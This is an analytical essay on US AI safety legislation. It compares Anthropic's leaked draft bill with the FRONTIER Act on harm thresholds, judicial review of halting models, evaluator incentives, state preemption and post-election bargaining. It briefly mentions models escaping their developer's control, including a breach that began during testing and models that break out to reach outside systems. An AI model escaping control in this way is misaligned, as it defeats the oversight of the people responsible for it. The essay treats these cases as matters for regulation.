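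### How much danger justifies a halt

Several critics objected to the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. They have a point that it is high, but the FRONTIER Act has the same one, and both bills took it from California's law or something very close to it. Anthropic's draft is narrower mainly because it covers fewer causes of harm. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, while the FRONTIER Act also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

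Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused damage on this scale. The government might still have been able to act, because the test in both bills is what a model might do. For example, an attack that causes $5 million of damage could be good evidence that the same model could cause $5 billion the next month.

How likely the harm has to be is probably more important. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of damage in the next month, and that halting it for that month would cost its developer $400 million. The expected damage is

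0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion

so a halt is worth it. But a judge might well decide that a 2% chance isn't an imminent risk.

Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out other obstacles in Anthropic's draft. By his reading, the Commerce Department would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge wouldn't defer to its view. The draft would also explicitly require the judge to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer ($400 million in the example), but not the harm it would avoid ($1 billion). Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

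### Whether to ask a judge first

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary's order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and the developer could then try to have it set aside. Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge first.

Officials acting alone could halt a safe model because they dislike the company that made it. If they needed a judge's approval, the judge could refuse to halt a dangerous one. In an example with invented numbers, there is a 10% chance in a given year that a developer has a truly dangerous model, and failing to halt it does society 100 units of harm. There is also a 20% chance that officials want to halt a safe model for political reasons. Acting alone, officials halt 80% of dangerous models and any safe one they want to halt. If they need a judge, the judge grants half of their justified requests and a tenth of their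 unjustified ones.

| Cost of halting a safe model | Expected loss if officials act alone | Expected loss if a judge decides first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 25 units | 7.0 | 6.5 |

Requiring a judge doubles the expected loss if a wrongful halt causes a loss of 5 units, but slightly reduces it if the halt causes a loss of 25. So people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about this clause, because their opinions of the officials who would use the power differ.

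The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, then forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock acknowledged that even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit the shutdown power if they didn't trust the executive branch. The journalist Kelsey Piper was less charitable, and saw the wish to limit it as a sign that Anthropic was terrified of a government that could stop it at any moment.

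We can't tell from the clause whether Anthropic was protecting its business or guarding against abuse, since either motive would lead it to ask for the same thing. One test would be to offer the company a compromise that let officials halt a model at once but required a judge to review the order within days. This would keep most of the protection against abuse if judges were good at telling abusive halts from legitimate ones, so a developer that mainly feared abuse should find it fairly acceptable.

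### One agency or several

Anthropic's draft would bar every federal department other than Commerce from suspending a model. This would be convenient for developers, who would have only one agency to deal with, but no other department could suspend a model if Commerce did nothing. If two agencies each acted independently on half of the serious cases, at least one would act on 75% of them. The real gain from a second agency would be smaller because both agency heads serve the same president.

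The clause would conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That is 20 times the FRONTIER Act's maximum daily penalty for a violation of its reporting or evaluation rules. But the Kill Switch Act covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

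Commerce's handling of chip exports gives some reason to want a backup. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and handing a case to prosecutors doesn't mean dropping it. Still, Anthropic's draft would rely on a department that large technology companies know how to reach.

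### Who picks the evaluators

Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act has a similar deadline, and the two bills differ mainly on licensing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that critics said evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft. Bullock expects evaluators to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks.

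Suppose an evaluator expects a developer to pay it $15 million a year for five years, or $75 million in total. If a harsh report creates a 30% chance of losing that contract, writing one costs the evaluator $22.5 million on average. An evaluator with three such contracts would lose $225 million if the government revoked its licence. It would then be better off financially writing the harsh report if leniency raised its chance of losing the licence by more than 10 percentage points. If evaluators didn't need licences, only the risk to its reputation would discourage leniency.

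The FRONTIER Act protects licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so it depends on the licence more than its supporters usually mention. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. A cautious evaluator might therefore flag every weakness it can think of, which would bury the important ones, but that is probably better than flagging nothing.

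### State laws and state judges

In June Anthropic had said that Congress shouldn't override state laws without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that the October draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's standard it shouldn't have overridden any of them.

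The draft also seemed to reach beyond AI laws. Calvin read one provision as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to protect people from an imminent catastrophe. At the time, eight states were asking courts to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, according to thezvi. If Calvin read the provision correctly, a state that won such a case might have been unable to enforce the ruling. The strongest enforcement so far has come from state attorneys general using general laws, so this clause may be the one in the draft that most damages credible enforcement.

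The draft's preemption is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations. A generous explanation is that Anthropic wanted strong state laws until a strong federal one replaced them, but that explanation requires the federal law to be strong.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days. He said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legislative form, and that the text didn't contain everything Anthropic would like to become law.

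| Objection | Cimino's answer |
|---|---|
| The draft overrides too many state laws | Anthropic will rewrite this part, to make clear that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model |
| A model is too hard to block | The standard must protect against abuse but mustn't be so high that nobody uses the power. Anthropic is open to discussion |
| The threshold for harm is too high | It comes from California law, and it's probably time to reconsider it |
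| Developers can choose lenient evaluators | Anthropic is considering ways to prevent this, and plans proposals on evaluators |
| The draft ignores the summer's incidents | It lets a court halt internal use, and makes developers report a model that breaks out and reaches outside systems |

Anthropic promises a specific change to the text only in its first answer. Stanciuc reports that the company later told lawmakers its wording on preemption was "not precise enough". Safety groups cared at least as much about blocking a model, but Anthropic's answer on that commits it to very little.

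Thezvi, one of Cimino's critics, claimed that an incident like the Hugging Face breach would trigger nothing under the draft because it caused too little harm. If Cimino's last point describes the text accurately, that claim is wrong, because the developer would at least have had to report the breach. Thezvi also called the power to halt internal use a big improvement, since earlier proposals had focused mostly on public releases.

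Cimino also said the bill wouldn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. This is surprising, given the reported ban on suspensions by other departments. The June suspension relied on export controls, which Commerce largely administers, so such a ban might not have prevented it.

Anthropic and the safety groups had repeatedly backed the same state bills, but when Anthropic wrote its own text, it evidently didn't get the groups' agreement first. Encode criticised Anthropic as harshly as it had criticised OpenAI, which should reassure people who worry that backing the same state bills had made Encode reluctant to accuse the company. Four days of criticism got Anthropic to promise changes, though we don't know whether the revised text will satisfy anyone.

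### Disputes over aims and disputes over power

Anthropic, Encode and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all want developers to test their models, publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their work. They disagree mostly about who can act when a test goes badly: a cabinet secretary, a judge, a state court or a licensed evaluator.

Some disputes are about aims. Bores and Calvin want a law that addresses the incidents of 2026 as well as catastrophes. Anthropic says it is still working out how the government could slow the whole industry when the risks call for it. The Trump administration seems to reject much of the project. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on safety plans and incident reports, though a state House committee had approved the bill without dissent. The bill then died in the state Senate.

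If a party would accept a clause with officials it trusted in charge, the dispute is probably over power rather than aims. Anthropic, for example, might accept a stronger shutdown power under a friendlier president, while a company that thinks outside evaluations are a waste of time would oppose them under any president. Elections should therefore affect disputes over power much more than disputes over aims.

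### Money in the election

Companies and investors opposed to AI regulation had promised to spend heavily on the November election. Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million a year earlier. Meta put $65 million into its own political effort but then took $25 million back, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer, quoted by thezvi. The Alliance for a Better Future, which wanted stricter rules, had planned to spend at least $10 million.

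Meta's spending is consistent with its public opposition to AI rules. The $25 million it withdrew is harder to interpret. Jay Shooster, whom thezvi also quotes, argued that opponents of regulation were spending far less than they had advertised, and that safety groups were stronger than Washington had expected. But companies also move money when races look already won or lost, or when the spending starts to embarrass them.

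Fundraising totals are a poor guide to influence. If a fund backs 20 candidates in safe seats and 19 of them win, it can claim a 95% success rate without having changed any result. To measure the money's effect, a researcher would need to compare similar races with and without it and check how the winners voted on AI.

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, is a mildly encouraging example for politicians who want to regulate. Four months after the White House attacked his bill, he beat a sitting state senator in a primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. This is only one race, and voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI.

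Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Because the poll question combined AI with data centres, some of the 56% may have been angry about electricity prices and had no view on who should license evaluators. The poll still suggests that opposing all AI regulation became riskier for politicians.

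### Bargaining after the election

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January they can block any bill that overrides state laws, and they can demand documents from developers, but passing a law will be harder.

| To do this | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| Overcome a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
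| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Lau and colleagues report that in November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She also wanted to expand incident reporting and to add audits and disclosure where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and she was prepared to go ahead without him. She published an outline on 19 November, but a week later there was still no bill text.

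The change to preemption takes away much of what a developer stood to gain from the FRONTIER Act. In the earlier example, a developer saved $40 million a year when a federal law replaced the state ones. If the federal law only sets a minimum, the developer saves nothing, because it still has to follow the stricter state laws. A developer that supported the act to avoid state laws now has little reason to support it, while one that mainly wanted its rivals held to a common standard still has some reason to.

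Safety groups have less reason to settle than they did in the summer. In the earlier example, a weak federal law that overrides state laws prevents a net 10 units of harm, and a strong one prevents 60. If the weak law were certain to pass, the groups should turn it down only if they thought holding out gave them more than a 17% chance of the strong one. In June, they might reasonably have doubted that their chances were that good. With Democrats in control of Congress, a chance above 17% looks more plausible, although Trump's veto limits how high it can be. The weak law would also have started preventing harm sooner, which is a reason not to wait.

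Developers may have more reason to settle on a federal law. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in five states, so without a federal law, developers can expect more state rules and more lawsuits. That makes preemption more valuable to developers just as Democrats have become less willing to offer it. Under the threat model, developers should be willing to accept stricter federal duties in exchange for uniform ones.

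There is some room for such a trade. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, has said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard. But he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety.

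Trump is still the main obstacle. He has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". Because he is so protective of the industry, he might sign a bill that overrides state laws, but he seems unlikely to sign one that mostly adds duties. Developers who prefer no federal law can therefore publicly support a strict bill and rely on him to veto it.

Even if Trump signed a bill in 2027, officials he appointed would enforce it until January 2029. The FRONTIER Act as introduced also lets state attorneys general sue, but a state has to suspend its case if the US Attorney General sues over the same violation, and can resume it only if the federal case ends without a binding decision. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of winning a $30 million penalty, for an expected penalty of $24 million. If the federal government then sues and accepts a binding settlement of $1 million, the developer pays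 only $1 million. Safety groups that want the states to act as a backup to weak federal enforcement would have to get this clause changed, in addition to winning the argument over preemption.
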